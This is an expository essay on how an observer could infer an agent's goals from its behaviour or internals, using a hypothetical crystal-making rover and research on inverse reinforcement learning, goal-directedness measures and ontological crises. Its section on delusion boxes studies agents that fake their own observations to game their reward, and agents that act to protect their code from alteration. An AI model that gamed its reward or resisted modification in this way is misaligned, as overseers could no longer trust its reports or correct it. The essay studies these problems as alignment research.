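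Long experience could make the two rovers behave differently. If storms come on half of all days and the second rover learns from its records, its estimate of the chance of a storm should fall from 80% towards 50%. If a crystal is still worth four times as much to it in a calm, it will start to favour routes that do well in calms. An observer could use this change to identify its utilities, but only by assuming that the rover learns well and that its utilities haven't changed.

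### Working backwards from behaviour to rewards

In AI, inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied this task for Markov decision processes in a 2000 paper and found that many reward functions usually make the same policy optimal, including some that don't explain the behaviour at all.

Suppose an observer sees the rover leave the crater, drive for a day and then stay at the ridge. If driving earns nothing and the discount factor is 0.9, this is the best policy as long as a day in the crater is worth no more than 0.9 of a day at the ridge. Rewards of 4 for the crater and 10 for the ridge meet this condition, but so do 8 and 10, 0 and 1, or even 0 and 0, since every policy is optimal when all rewards are zero. Ng and Russell excluded such degenerate solutions by looking for rewards that make the observed actions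 better than the alternatives by as much as possible, with a penalty for large rewards. This lets the observer choose one function, but the rover's behaviour supports the others equally well.

The observer can learn more by changing the environment. If the ridge were k days' drive away, a rover with a reward of 4 for each day in the crater and 10 for each day at the ridge would go there only if 10 × 0.9ᵏ were greater than 4. It would make an eight-day drive but not a nine-day one. An observer who saw this could conclude that, if a day at the ridge is worth 10, a day in the crater is worth between about 3.9 and 4.3.

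Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that an experimenter who can choose any environment needs only a few experiments to recover the rewards as fully as behaviour allows. The method is like guessing a number by repeatedly halving the range. An experimenter with a limited set of environments can learn no more than she would by trying them all, so the practical problem is to find the few that rule out the most reward functions.

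These results assume that the agent always chooses optimally and keeps the same goal in every environment. The observer also has to know how the agent discounts the future. If she assumed the rover's discount factor was 0.95, she would infer from the same switch between eight and nine days that the crater's value to the rover is between 6.3 and 6.6.

Company doesn't automatically make behaviour pick out one utility function. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a person acts alongside the machine and can try to clear up its uncertainty about what she wants. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that this method still leaves more than one possible reward function when there is only one task, and proposes using several tasks.

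### Agents that make mistakes

Varying the environment doesn't help if we don't know how rational the agent is. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat behaviour as the product of two things, a reward function and a planner, which is a rule for turning any reward function into a policy. A rover that usually drives to the ridge but sometimes gets lost might have a reward for crystals and a planner that misreads maps. At least three other pairs produce exactly the same behaviour:

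- a perfect planner, with a reward for each move the rover in fact makes;
- a planner that makes those moves whatever the reward, with a reward of zero for everything;
- a planner that does the opposite of what the map-misreading planner would do with any given reward, with a penalty for every crystal.

Under the last of these pairs, the rover hates crystals and keeps making them by mistake. The pairs predict the same behaviour in every possible environment, so no experiment on the rover's behaviour can distinguish them.

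Mindermann and Armstrong show that choosing the simplest pair, as scientists often do with rival hypotheses, doesn't favour the right one. They measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that specifies it. Any program for the true pair has to produce the rover's moves and identify which are mistakes. A program for the second pair has to do little more than produce the moves, and a program for the third needs only the true pair with two minus signs added. In Kripke's example, plus at least looks simpler than quus, but here some wrong pairs are as simple as the right one.

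The observer therefore needs assumptions about which actions count as mistakes, and can't get them from the agent's behaviour. Shah, whom Filan (2020) interviewed about this problem, had worked with three colleagues on learning an agent's biases and goals at the same time. They still had to assume either that they knew the agent's goals in some tasks or that the agent was close to rational. Learning the biases worked better than assuming the wrong ones, but this gain was smaller than the loss from the approximations their method needed.

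### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

A common assumption is that an agent makes small mistakes more often than large ones. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses this assumption to quantify the intentional stance. It measures how well a given utility function predicts what an agent does, rather than trying to identify which goal the agent has.

They start with a set of model policies. For each level of expected utility that an agent could reach, the set contains the policy that reaches it while otherwise choosing as randomly as possible. This allows for agents of every level of skill. The maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, of a policy π with respect to a utility function U is

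MEG(π) = max over m of E[ Σ ( log m(D | information) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here m is one of the model policies, and m(D | information) is the probability it gives to the agent's decision D, given what the agent knows when deciding. There are n options, so a random guess is right with probability 1/n. The sum runs over all the agent's decisions, and E is the average over the agent's actual behaviour. The result measures how much better the best model predicts the agent than random guessing does.

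In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a small grid, with cheese on its left or right with equal probability. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. The model that predicts the mouse best also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the average log probability it gives to the mouse's moves is

0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50

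Random guessing gives log 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moved at random would score 0.

A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because consistent failure is no more likely to be an accident than consistent success. They suggest that anyone who dislikes the result can give negative scores to agents that do worse than chance. That would distinguish the mouse that wants cheese from the mouse that avoids it, but only by assuming that neither is trying to do the opposite of what it does.

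When we don't know the agent's utility function, we can choose a variable, such as whether the mouse gets the cheese, and take the highest score over all utility functions of that variable. If we choose the agent's own actions, any agent that doesn't choose randomly gets the maximum score, so Shah's objection applies again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving actions out of the variables they use.

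They tested the measure on a simulated agent that had to reach a goal in a 4-by-10 grid without being blown off a cliff. The score fell as they made the agent act more randomly. They also enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the true utility function fell, because reaching a large goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. But the highest score over all utility functions of the agent's position stayed high. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so a function that assigned value only to those squares predicted its behaviour well. The measure can therefore give strong evidence that an agent has some goal while favouring a narrower goal than the one its designer specified.

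A low score doesn't show that an agent has no goal. The rover whose wheels have sunk into sand can't affect how many crystals it makes, so its score for crystals is zero, even though its controller still evaluates plans.

### Objections to the measure

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure can be objective. They imagine a mouse that wants cheese in a grid without any. No way of searching is better than another, so searching looks the same as wandering. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes. In both cases, if every move leads to the same utility, the measure gives zero. That seems right for a measure of evidence, since we can't learn what the mouse wants from its moves.

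Their point about how finely we describe goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece or any piece, and to eat it now or merely to claim it. Moving the cheese to another grid or delaying the meal could rule out some of these goals, but we can always describe the remaining ones more finely. MacDermott and colleagues agree that the score depends heavily on the variables we choose, so anyone who reports a score should say which variables it is for. This doesn't make the score arbitrary, because once the variables are fixed, it is a fact about the mouse that one function predicts its choices better than another.

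Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice, where each one's best move depends on what the other will do. The calculations quickly become unmanageable as the number of options grows. This problem doesn't arise for the rover because it acts alone, so an agent without company is the easiest case for a measure of this kind.

### Looking for goals inside the agent

If behaviour leaves several possibilities open, we can look inside the agent for evidence. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) compare the probability of getting a policy by picking one at random with the probability of getting it by picking a reward function at random and then finding a good policy for it. A stricter version uses sparse rewards, which are zero almost everywhere, because earning them usually takes planning. They also trained a classifier to recognise from a language model's internal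 activity whether its training signal had been sparse. The classifier worked fairly well on models trained on a different set of mathematics problems too. But it detected a kind of training, and treating this as evidence of a goal assumes that such training produces goals.

Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that goals leave a recognisable trace, because different systems can pursue the same goal in very different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This shows that weights can be hard to read, but they must still contain the information, because anyone with examples of both tasks could run a network on them and see which it did well.

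In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the behaviour of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, and examined its internal states. They gave it text maps of square grids and asked it to move to a goal one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares wide and ranged from open floors to mazes. The model chose an optimal move less often on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Its performance didn't change significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal.

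Other grids contained a key. When the model needed it to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model may have learned from its training data that keys are usually worth having. An observer who saw only these runs might reasonably conclude that keys had some utility for the model, although the instructions gave them none.

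The researchers then trained probes, small networks meant to read information from a model's internal activity. One probe identified what was in each square with about 70% accuracy. On average, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was worse at finding walls. About 58% of the model's wrong moves, on average, would have been right if the grid had matched the probe's reconstruction. In those cases, the model may have been pursuing the goal with an inaccurate map.

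This is a promising way to separate belief from utility, but an inaccurate map will also make some wrong moves look right by chance. Overall, the true grid predicted the model's moves better than the reconstructed one did. The researchers attribute this to the probe's limit of one position each for the model and the goal. When they allowed several possible positions, the reconstructed maps accounted for more moves than the true grid did, but this also makes it easier for a move to count as right.

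Another probe predicted the model's moves from its activity. Just after the model had reasoned about the task, the probe predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Before the reasoning, it predicted the next move correctly only 42% of the time but did better on longer sequences, getting the first five moves right in 7% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. So the model seems to represent a rough plan and narrow it to the next step as it reasons.

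It is less clear whether the model uses the states that the probes read. The researchers replaced parts of its internal activity with activity from a grid where the model or the goal was somewhere else. This changed its moves only when done in every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer where a probe could read the map had no effect. The researchers had also told the model its goal, so the study tested whether it pursued a known goal, not whether anyone could discover an unknown one. A probe that finds the goal's position shows that the model represents where the goal is, which it could do without wanting to go there.

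### Asking the agent, or opening it up

Language alone would not tell us which rover we have. If the rover said that a storm was 80% likely, we could conclude that it was the second rover only if we assumed it was sincere and knew what it meant by "80%" and "storm". This need to interpret its words is why Davidson's theory treats meaning as a third unknown. Mindermann and Armstrong's result also applies to speech, since speaking is a kind of behaviour, so the planner that makes crystals by mistake could also say "I want crystals" by mistake.

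Rewarding accurate answers doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose we ask for the probability q of a storm, and take away 10(1 − q)² crystals if there is a storm and 10q² if there is a calm. An agent that values crystals equally in storms and calms does best by reporting what it believes. The second rover believes the probability is 80% but does best by reporting 50%, because it minds losing crystals four times as much in a calm.

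Still, talking would give us far more evidence. We could ask the rover about storms it will never see and routes it could never take, and check whether its answers were consistent. We accept this kind of evidence from people because we assume they mostly mean what they say and mostly know what they want. These assumptions are reasonable for people, but we would need a separate reason to make them about a machine.

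Examining the mechanism could settle some questions that speech leaves open. In the second rover, we might find one stored number that changes whenever the weather sensor detects a storm, and another that multiplies the value of crystals and never changes with the weather record. The first behaves like a belief and the second like part of a utility function. We could test this by altering each number and seeing which of the rover's forecasts and choices changed. MacDermott and colleagues also think that understanding a system's internal workings could reveal which variables its goal depends on. They think this could be more reliable than observing behaviour when the system's surroundings change, although they consider such methods immature.

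Knowing the mechanism would also rule out some of Mindermann and Armstrong's alternatives. If the controller predicts how many crystals each plan will produce and selects the plan with the most, we have no reason to say that it ignores rewards. Saying that it hates crystals and is built to choose the worst plan would differ only in wording, because "hates" would then only mean that the controller selects plans that produce more crystals.

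Some rovers' controllers would not determine a single utility function. An engineer could save memory by storing only the products of probability and utility, which are 0.5 for a storm and 0.5 for a calm in both rovers. Nothing in the controller would then make it the first rover or the second, so an observer who couldn't tell which it was would not be missing any fact. If the controller stored probabilities and utilities separately, she could identify the quantity that the rover maximises, but she would still have to work out whether that quantity represented crystals, glinting objects or its own value in memory.

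## What in the world a lone agent's utility function is about

The rover's controller might be maximising the number of crystals in the camera's picture, in the rover's model of its surroundings, or on the planet. On an ordinary day all three numbers are the same, so we can't tell from a record of ordinary days which of them the rover's utility depends on.

### The camera, the model and the planet

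The counts come apart if the rover can fool itself. Suppose the engineers left a test photograph of 100 crystals on board, and the rover can tape it over its own lens. It can also delete entries from its memory. One morning there are no crystals yet, and the rover has three plans:

| Plan | Camera's count tonight | Model's count tonight | Crystals on the planet tonight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make crystals at the ridge | 10 | 10 | 10 |
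| Tape the photograph over the lens | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Tape it on, then delete the memory of doing so | 100 | 100 | 0 |

If the rover's utility is the camera's count, both plans that use the photograph are better than going to the ridge. If its utility is the count that the model will contain tonight, the rover also has to delete the memory. If its utility is the number of crystals on the planet, the rover should go to the ridge.

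The three counts are different, even though the rover has to predict them all with its present model, its only access to the future. A person can predict that a drug would make her believe she was rich without predicting that it would make her rich. Similarly, a rover can choose its plans by the crystals it expects on the planet, although its expectations may be wrong. If its utility is the number of crystals on the planet, and three of its ten have fallen into the grinder unnoticed, its utility is 7, even though it calculates 10 from its model.

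### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) studied a general version of the photograph. Their delusion box sits between an agent and its environment and can change what the agent observes. The box initially lets every observation through unchanged, and the agent reprograms it as part of each action. They asked which of four idealised agents would use the box.

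A reinforcement-learning agent, which maximises a reward that arrives with its observations, would set the box to always give the highest reward. Ring and Orseau also calculated how confident the agent must be that the box exists before using it is the better choice. Let the rover's reward be 1 for a picture of 100 crystals and 0.1 for a picture of ten, and let p be the probability that the photograph will work. Using the photograph is worth at least p. Not using it is worth at most 0.1p + (1 − p), which generously assumes that the rover could earn the full reward from real crystals if the photograph didn't work. The photograph is therefore better when p is above 1/1.9, or about 53%.

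An agent whose goal is to observe a certain result would use the box whenever that was quicker than bringing the result about. An agent that tries to predict its observations would program the box to produce a predictable sequence. Only the fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, would avoid constant use of the box, because it can't learn about its environment from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau argued for these claims but did not fully prove them.

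They then let the environment alter the agent's code, so that the agent could in effect die. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. Such a rover would tape up the photograph and spend the rest of its time protecting itself. It would do this even if nobody else deceived it, so being alone does not prevent the problem. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) later treated delusion boxes as one of several ways reinforcement-learning agents can go wrong, and suggested remedies for each.

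### Utility computed from a model

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed calculating utility in two steps. The agent infers a model of its environment from its history of observations and actions, and then uses the model to estimate what state the environment is in. The utility of a history h is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h) × u(h, z)

where z is a possible history of the environment's hidden states and P(z | h) is the probability that the model gives it. If the rover tapes the photograph over its lens, that action is part of h. The model will therefore give a high probability to an empty hopper, whatever the camera registers, and the rover will expect almost no utility from the plan.

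In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment contains three switches that change by fixed rules, except that one of them has a 1% chance of going the wrong way at each step. The agent can observe two of the switches and scores a point each time it correctly guesses the third. It can also overwrite its own observations, but it leaves them alone. Overwriting them would earn nothing, because the score depends on the third switch, and it would lower the agent's later score, because the random changes make old observations less and less useful and bring its guesses closer to chance.

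Hibbard noted that this reason doesn't apply if nothing in the environment is random. An agent that had learned the rules perfectly would no longer need to observe anything, so it would have no reason to keep its lens clear, though it still wouldn't gain anything by fooling itself.

Hibbard also admitted that his method is impossible without some prior information about the environment. The rover has to learn its model, so the engineer can't know beforehand which part of the model will stand for crystals. She has to supply a description, perhaps with pictures and a melting point, and a procedure for matching it to something in the model. The description may match nothing, in which case the rover either fails or keeps looking. It may also match several things, such as crystals and glassy pebbles. Hibbard thought that engineers who build machines for the physical world will usually know enough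 to write a good description. He argued that reward signals don't avoid the problem, since a signal that accurately guides an agent's actions already contains a lot of information about its environment.

Hibbard supports his case with two examples rather than a proof about agents in general. The method also can't make up for a bad model. In a separate note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, he remarked that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

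### Flies and small dark things

Even if the rover's utility depends on a quantity in its model, we still need to know what that quantity represents. Philosophers have discussed the same problem in frogs. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, and in its pond these are nearly all flies. It will also snap at a lead pellet rolled past it. In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues found fibres in the frog's optic nerve that respond to small dark moving objects. When these fibres fire, the frog's brain might be representing a fly, some food or a small dark moving thing.

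Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection can't determine whether the frog's signal represents flies or small dark things. As long as the small dark things in the pond were flies, a frog that snapped at one also snapped at the other, and did equally well. Ruth Millikan answered that what the signal represents depends on how the rest of the frog uses it. Her hoverfly's rule came from what helped its ancestors, and snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when it put food in their stomachs. So on her view the signal represents food, and a frog that snaps at a pellet has made a mistake. Karen Neander replied that the signal represents what the frog's visual system has the function of detecting, which is something small, dark and moving. On her view, a frog that snaps at a pellet has seen correctly, even though it gets no food.

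Both answers apply to the rover that collects glassy pebbles. Its camera detects glinting objects, so on Neander's approach its count probably represents those. On Millikan's, what the count represents depends on what happens to the objects afterwards. If the rover's line has survived by building copies of itself out of crystals, and pebbles are useless for this, the count represents crystals and counting a pebble is an error. If nothing ever happens to the contents of the hopper, there is much less reason to say that the count represents crystals. Neither approach requires the frog or the rover to have a word for what it is after.

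### Twin Earth and the use of names

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam described Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that its rivers and lakes contain a liquid with a different chemical formula, XYZ. Nobody could tell XYZ from water without modern chemistry. In 1750, an Englishman and his double on Twin Earth would have had the same thoughts and sensations about what they called "water". Putnam argued that their words still referred to different liquids, because each man had learned the word from samples of the liquid on his own planet.

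Two identical rovers could be on different planets. The dust on one planet melts and cools into quartz, while the dust on the other forms a compound that the rover's instruments can't distinguish from quartz. The rovers' controllers are identical, but if Putnam's conclusion applies to them, one rover's utility function is about quartz and the other's is about the look-alike. If someone then swapped the rovers overnight, each would from then on make the wrong substance by its own utility function.

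His conclusion may not apply to the rovers. People in 1750 meant "water" to cover whatever was the same liquid as their samples, and they could accept that something might look like water without being water. A rover might count anything that passes its tests. Both substances pass, so in that case neither rover would have made a mistake after the swap. We could investigate by giving a rover an instrument that can tell the two apart. If it then threw out any old stock that didn't match its earliest samples, it was probably trying to make one substance all along. If the new readings didn't change what it did, its utility function was probably about anything that passed the old tests.

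According to Saul Kripke's account of names, somebody first attaches a name to a thing, and other people then pick the name up from one another. This lets us refer to things we have never encountered. Putnam said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other speakers could tell the difference. A lone agent such as the rover can't borrow anyone's knowledge of crystals in this way. Its preferences can only be about things it has encountered or can represent by combining features it already knows.

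A name also lets people keep track of a thing while they change their minds about how to recognise it. The rover could do this without words by keeping a sample in a drawer and comparing new crystals with it. But the sample is a crystal, a glinting object and a thing that fits in a drawer, so the rover also needs a way of comparing things that gives more weight to density or hardness than to glint. Words don't automatically solve this problem either, since a person who points at the sample and says "crystal" could mean any of those things. Donald Davidson thought that settling what a thought is about took a second creature, but a stored sample and a set of scales seem to settle at least part of it.

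### When the agent's physics changes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's example of a diamond maximiser raises another difficulty. This agent is meant only to make as much diamond as possible, and its utility is the number of carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. At first its physics treats all carbon atoms as identical. Then it discovers that every carbon atom has six protons, but that about one in a hundred has seven neutrons instead of six. A diamond with 1,000 suitably bonded atoms is worth 1,000 if the heavier atoms count and about 990 if they don't. The original utility function doesn't determine which value is right, because it was defined for a physics without neutrons.

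An agent's ontology is the set of things and properties it uses to model the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) uses "ontological crisis" for a change of ontology that leaves the agent's goal undefined. His example is an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new theory may not include atoms as clearly defined objects. The agent could avoid such crises if its utility depended only on its observations, which a new theory doesn't redefine. De Blanc rejected this solution because observations only indirectly show what engineers want an agent to achieve.

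His own method translates the utility function from the old model to the new one. Each model has a finite number of hidden states, with probabilities for what the agent will observe in each state and for where each action will take it. We look for a map φ that gives, for every state s of the new model, a probability for each state of the old one. The new utility of s is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t | s) × U_old(t)

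where the sum runs over the old states t. To choose φ, we also need a map in the other direction. Then we can take a state of the new model, translate it into the old model, predict there what an action will do, and translate the result back. The best pair of maps makes these roundabout predictions match the direct ones as closely as possible, for both models and for observations as well as actions.

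de Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent thinks the corridor has four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Then it discovers that there are five squares. A computer search for the best maps gave the results in the first two columns below. The third column shows what becomes of his agent's goal, and I've added a column for an agent that wanted to be on the old square 2:

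| New square | Old square | Utility if the goal was the right-hand end | Utility if the goal was old square 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (50.3%) or 3 (49.6%) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent should sensibly stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor. For the other agent, the middle square is about half as good as square 2, but its old goal doesn't imply this. It may have wanted to be one step from the left-hand end, in which case the middle square is worth nothing, or to be in the left half of the corridor but away from the end, in which case the new squares don't divide neatly. The search also found several pairs of maps that no small change would improve, and de Blanc reported the best of ten attempts. He called the method ad hoc, and it would take too much computation for large models.

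A more basic limitation is that the method chooses φ by comparing predictions, without using any information about what the agent values. Carbon atoms with six and seven neutrons behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so the method would probably count both as carbon, which is what a jeweller would want. But suppose an agent values crystals it made itself above identical ones that fell from the sky. If the two kinds look and behave the same in its old model, the method could swap them without making any prediction worse.

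### Variables that may match nothing

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth describes a similar difficulty for an AI system trying to serve a person's values. The person cares about things she infers rather than observes, such as whether a stranger is happy and doesn't just look happy. But "happy stranger" is a variable in her model of the world, and the system has to find out what, if anything, it corresponds to outside the model. If she cares about the happiness of ghosts, the variable corresponds to nothing. Wentworth concludes that asking whether her values are "actually" satisfied is a "type error", because they are defined only within her model.

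The system could use her model of the world, which may predict badly, or its own better model, which may not include the things she cares about. It also can't just show her pictures of possible worlds and ask her to rank them. She might overlook a massacre that the pictures didn't show, and the system might learn that she only minds massacres that are reported.

A lone agent that has replaced its model of the world is in much the same position towards its earlier self. Sometimes a variable in the old model matches something real. Wentworth points out that even an alien could recognise the pattern we call a tree, because examining one tree helps to predict what others will be like. A lone agent can use the same test, since it depends on successful prediction and not on agreement with others.

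Some cases fall between trees and ghosts. Many chemists around 1800 thought that heat was a weightless fluid, caloric, which nobody could create or destroy. Suppose a rover shares this theory and its utility is the amount of caloric in its crystals. When it learns that there is no such fluid, thermal energy is the obvious substitute. Under the old theory, the rover could get more caloric only by collecting it from somewhere else, so it gathered heat from sunlit rocks. But it can produce thermal energy by rubbing two crystals together, so after the substitution it would sit still and do that instead. I don't see anything in the old utility function that makes this substitution right or wrong.

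A commenter on *The Pointers Problem* argued that nobody should impose a translation on an agent from outside, because the agent can have preferences about how to handle its own mistaken concepts. This is plausible for people, who have often had to deal with mistaken concepts. For example, someone who stops believing in ghosts may decide that she cared about the memory of the dead all along. A rover may have no such preferences unless its engineer gave it some.

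She could also try to prevent the problem. One proposal is to give the agent a coarse model that never changes, and to let it adopt only theories that come with a translation into that model. The diamond maximiser would keep "carbon" as a basic term, and any new physical theory would have to specify what counted as carbon. The agent's goal would then always be defined, but it could never adopt a true theory that lacked such a translation.

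### Preferences without complete worlds

The diamond problem looks especially hard if utility has to be a function of complete physical worlds, because the agent then can't specify its goal until it has the right physics. Abram Demski rejects this assumption in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*. He uses the Bolker–Jeffrey framework, in which an agent assigns desirabilities to propositions. The agent can prefer "there will be ten crystals tonight" to "there will be four" without any view about which arrangements of particles would make either true. There needn't be a most detailed level of description from which all its preferences follow.

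The framework also shows how much coherence requires of the diamond maximiser when it learns about neutrons. Suppose the proposition that the next atom it adds will be diamond has a desirability of 1, and it now gives a 1% probability to such an atom being heavy. Since the desirability of a proposition is a weighted average, the agent needs

0.99 × des(light) + 0.01 × des(heavy) = 1

if the original desirability is to stay the same. Both kinds of atom could have a desirability of 1. Or a heavy atom could be worth 0 and a light one about 1.01. So the agent can carry its old preference into the new physics in more than one coherent way, and it still has to choose. What Demski's approach removes is the need to make every such choice before the agent can be said to prefer anything.

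He also objects to the requirement that utility be computable from a complete description of the world. Suppose a rover that never wears out wants to launch a flare at least once, so the world is worth 1 if it ever does and 0 if it never does. A program that reads through the world's history can return 1 when it reaches a launch, but it can never return 0, because a launch might come later. The utility is therefore not computable, even though the preference still seems intelligible.

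Someone who wants utility to be computable may be glad to exclude it, because on each day the rover can do just as well by launching tomorrow, and so may put the launch off forever and end up with 0. Demski's alternative doesn't make the calculation easy either. Even if the rover can calculate the probability of any finite series of events, there may be no way to calculate the probability that it will ever launch. This matters less for a real rover, whose battery will fail one day, but the argument about particles applies to a rover with any lifespan.

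### Utility functions that mention the agent

A utility function can also be about the agent that has it. *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility* (Skalse, 2018) describes two copies of an agent in the same environment, where the agent's goal is to gain resources. Each copy tries to get the resources for itself, so the two work toward different states of the world. If a utility function assigns numbers to states of the world, the copies have different utility functions even though their code is identical.

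The same thing would happen if the engineers had sent two rovers with instructions to maximise "crystals in my hopper". If one hopper contains ten crystals and the other four, that state of the planet is worth 10 to one rover and 4 to the other. With "crystals on the planet" as the goal, it would be worth 14 to both. Robert Miles, commenting on Skalse's post, explained that code containing "me" doesn't assign numbers to states of the world until we specify which agent is running it.

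The code doesn't need to contain anything like the word "me". Linda Linsefors pointed out that two agents that learn from rewards will each pursue their own reward signal, and the two signals are physically distinct. A rover's count might depend on its own hopper simply because its sensor is connected to that hopper. Another commenter suggested that very intelligent copies would avoid conflict by adopting a shared utility function before they had observed anything. Chris van Merwijk replied that an agent might not know it had copies, or might be unable to rewrite itself without outside equipment.

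A lone rover has nobody to compete with, so "crystals in my hopper" and "crystals in any hopper" give the same number throughout its life. The difference could still matter to it, because if the rover built a second hopper and left it at the ridge, it would have to either count the crystals inside or ignore them. Company would help an observer here, because a second rover would soon show which goal the first one had.

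### Goals as signs

The orthogonality thesis says that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. It assumes that an agent can become more intelligent and keep the same goal. One critique, based on semiotics (the study of signs), argues that a goal is a sign, a representation inside the agent, and that a sign gets its meaning from its relations to other signs. On this view, a more intelligent agent knows more, so its goal is related to more things and has a different meaning. The critic concludes that very intelligent agents can't have very simple goals.

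The critic's example is an agent that has learned to find yellow cheese in a video game. A simple agent represents the cheese as a coloured shape in a maze. A highly intelligent one understands that the maze is part of a game running on a computer. If the intelligent agent finds itself somewhere without cheese, it may plan to build a new game with cheese in it. It now represents the cheese as software, and the critic thinks this gives it a different goal.

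One reply is that we can describe both agents from outside, as wanting the same cheese but understanding it to different degrees, one better than the other. Another reply is that new knowledge may change how a sign is related to other signs without changing what it stands for. Putnam's view of water supports this. A chemist knows far more about water than a child, but when they are both thirsty they want the same liquid. When asked in which direction greater intelligence would push an agent's goals, the critic couldn't name one, though he expected agents with similar intelligence and surroundings to end up with similar goals.

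The critic is right that learning can force an agent to reinterpret its goal, as the diamond maximiser must when it discovers neutrons. But the goal needn't become more complicated. "Count every atom with six protons" is about as simple as "count every carbon atom". He also argues that machines will absorb human values because they learn human language, in which words like "should" already have many associations. Even if he is right, that argument doesn't apply to a rover that has never learned a language.

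The essay *Ah Motiva 2* gives a different account of how values survive new ideas. It argues that valuing something requires being able to refer to it, and that reference depends on much of the agent. A person who likes blueberries has eyes trained to spot them and hands used to picking them. If she had different hands, she would need different skills to find out what blueberries are. On this account, we couldn't locate the rover's preference for crystals in a single number, because the number would be about crystals only thanks to the camera, the mirror and the wheels that bring the rover to them.

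The essay also holds that reference is open-ended. To refer to a real thing is to be able to get to it through whatever one later learns, so nobody can list in advance everything that might be relevant. Some values allow for this by specifying a process. People who value parliamentary government want a parliament to decide questions that nobody has thought of yet, and they can want this without ranking all possible worlds. Similarly, an engineer could give the rover a procedure for revising its goal instead of a permanent definition of "crystal". The rover might, for example, keep whichever interpretation best fits the samples in its drawer.

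But a parliament that can't understand a new technology may lose power to people who can, and the essay concludes that a process can last only if it can take in new ways of thinking. Members of a parliament can learn these from one another, but the rover's procedure would have to handle concepts its engineer never imagined without such help. If it compared crystals only by density and hardness, it couldn't determine whether neutrons mattered.
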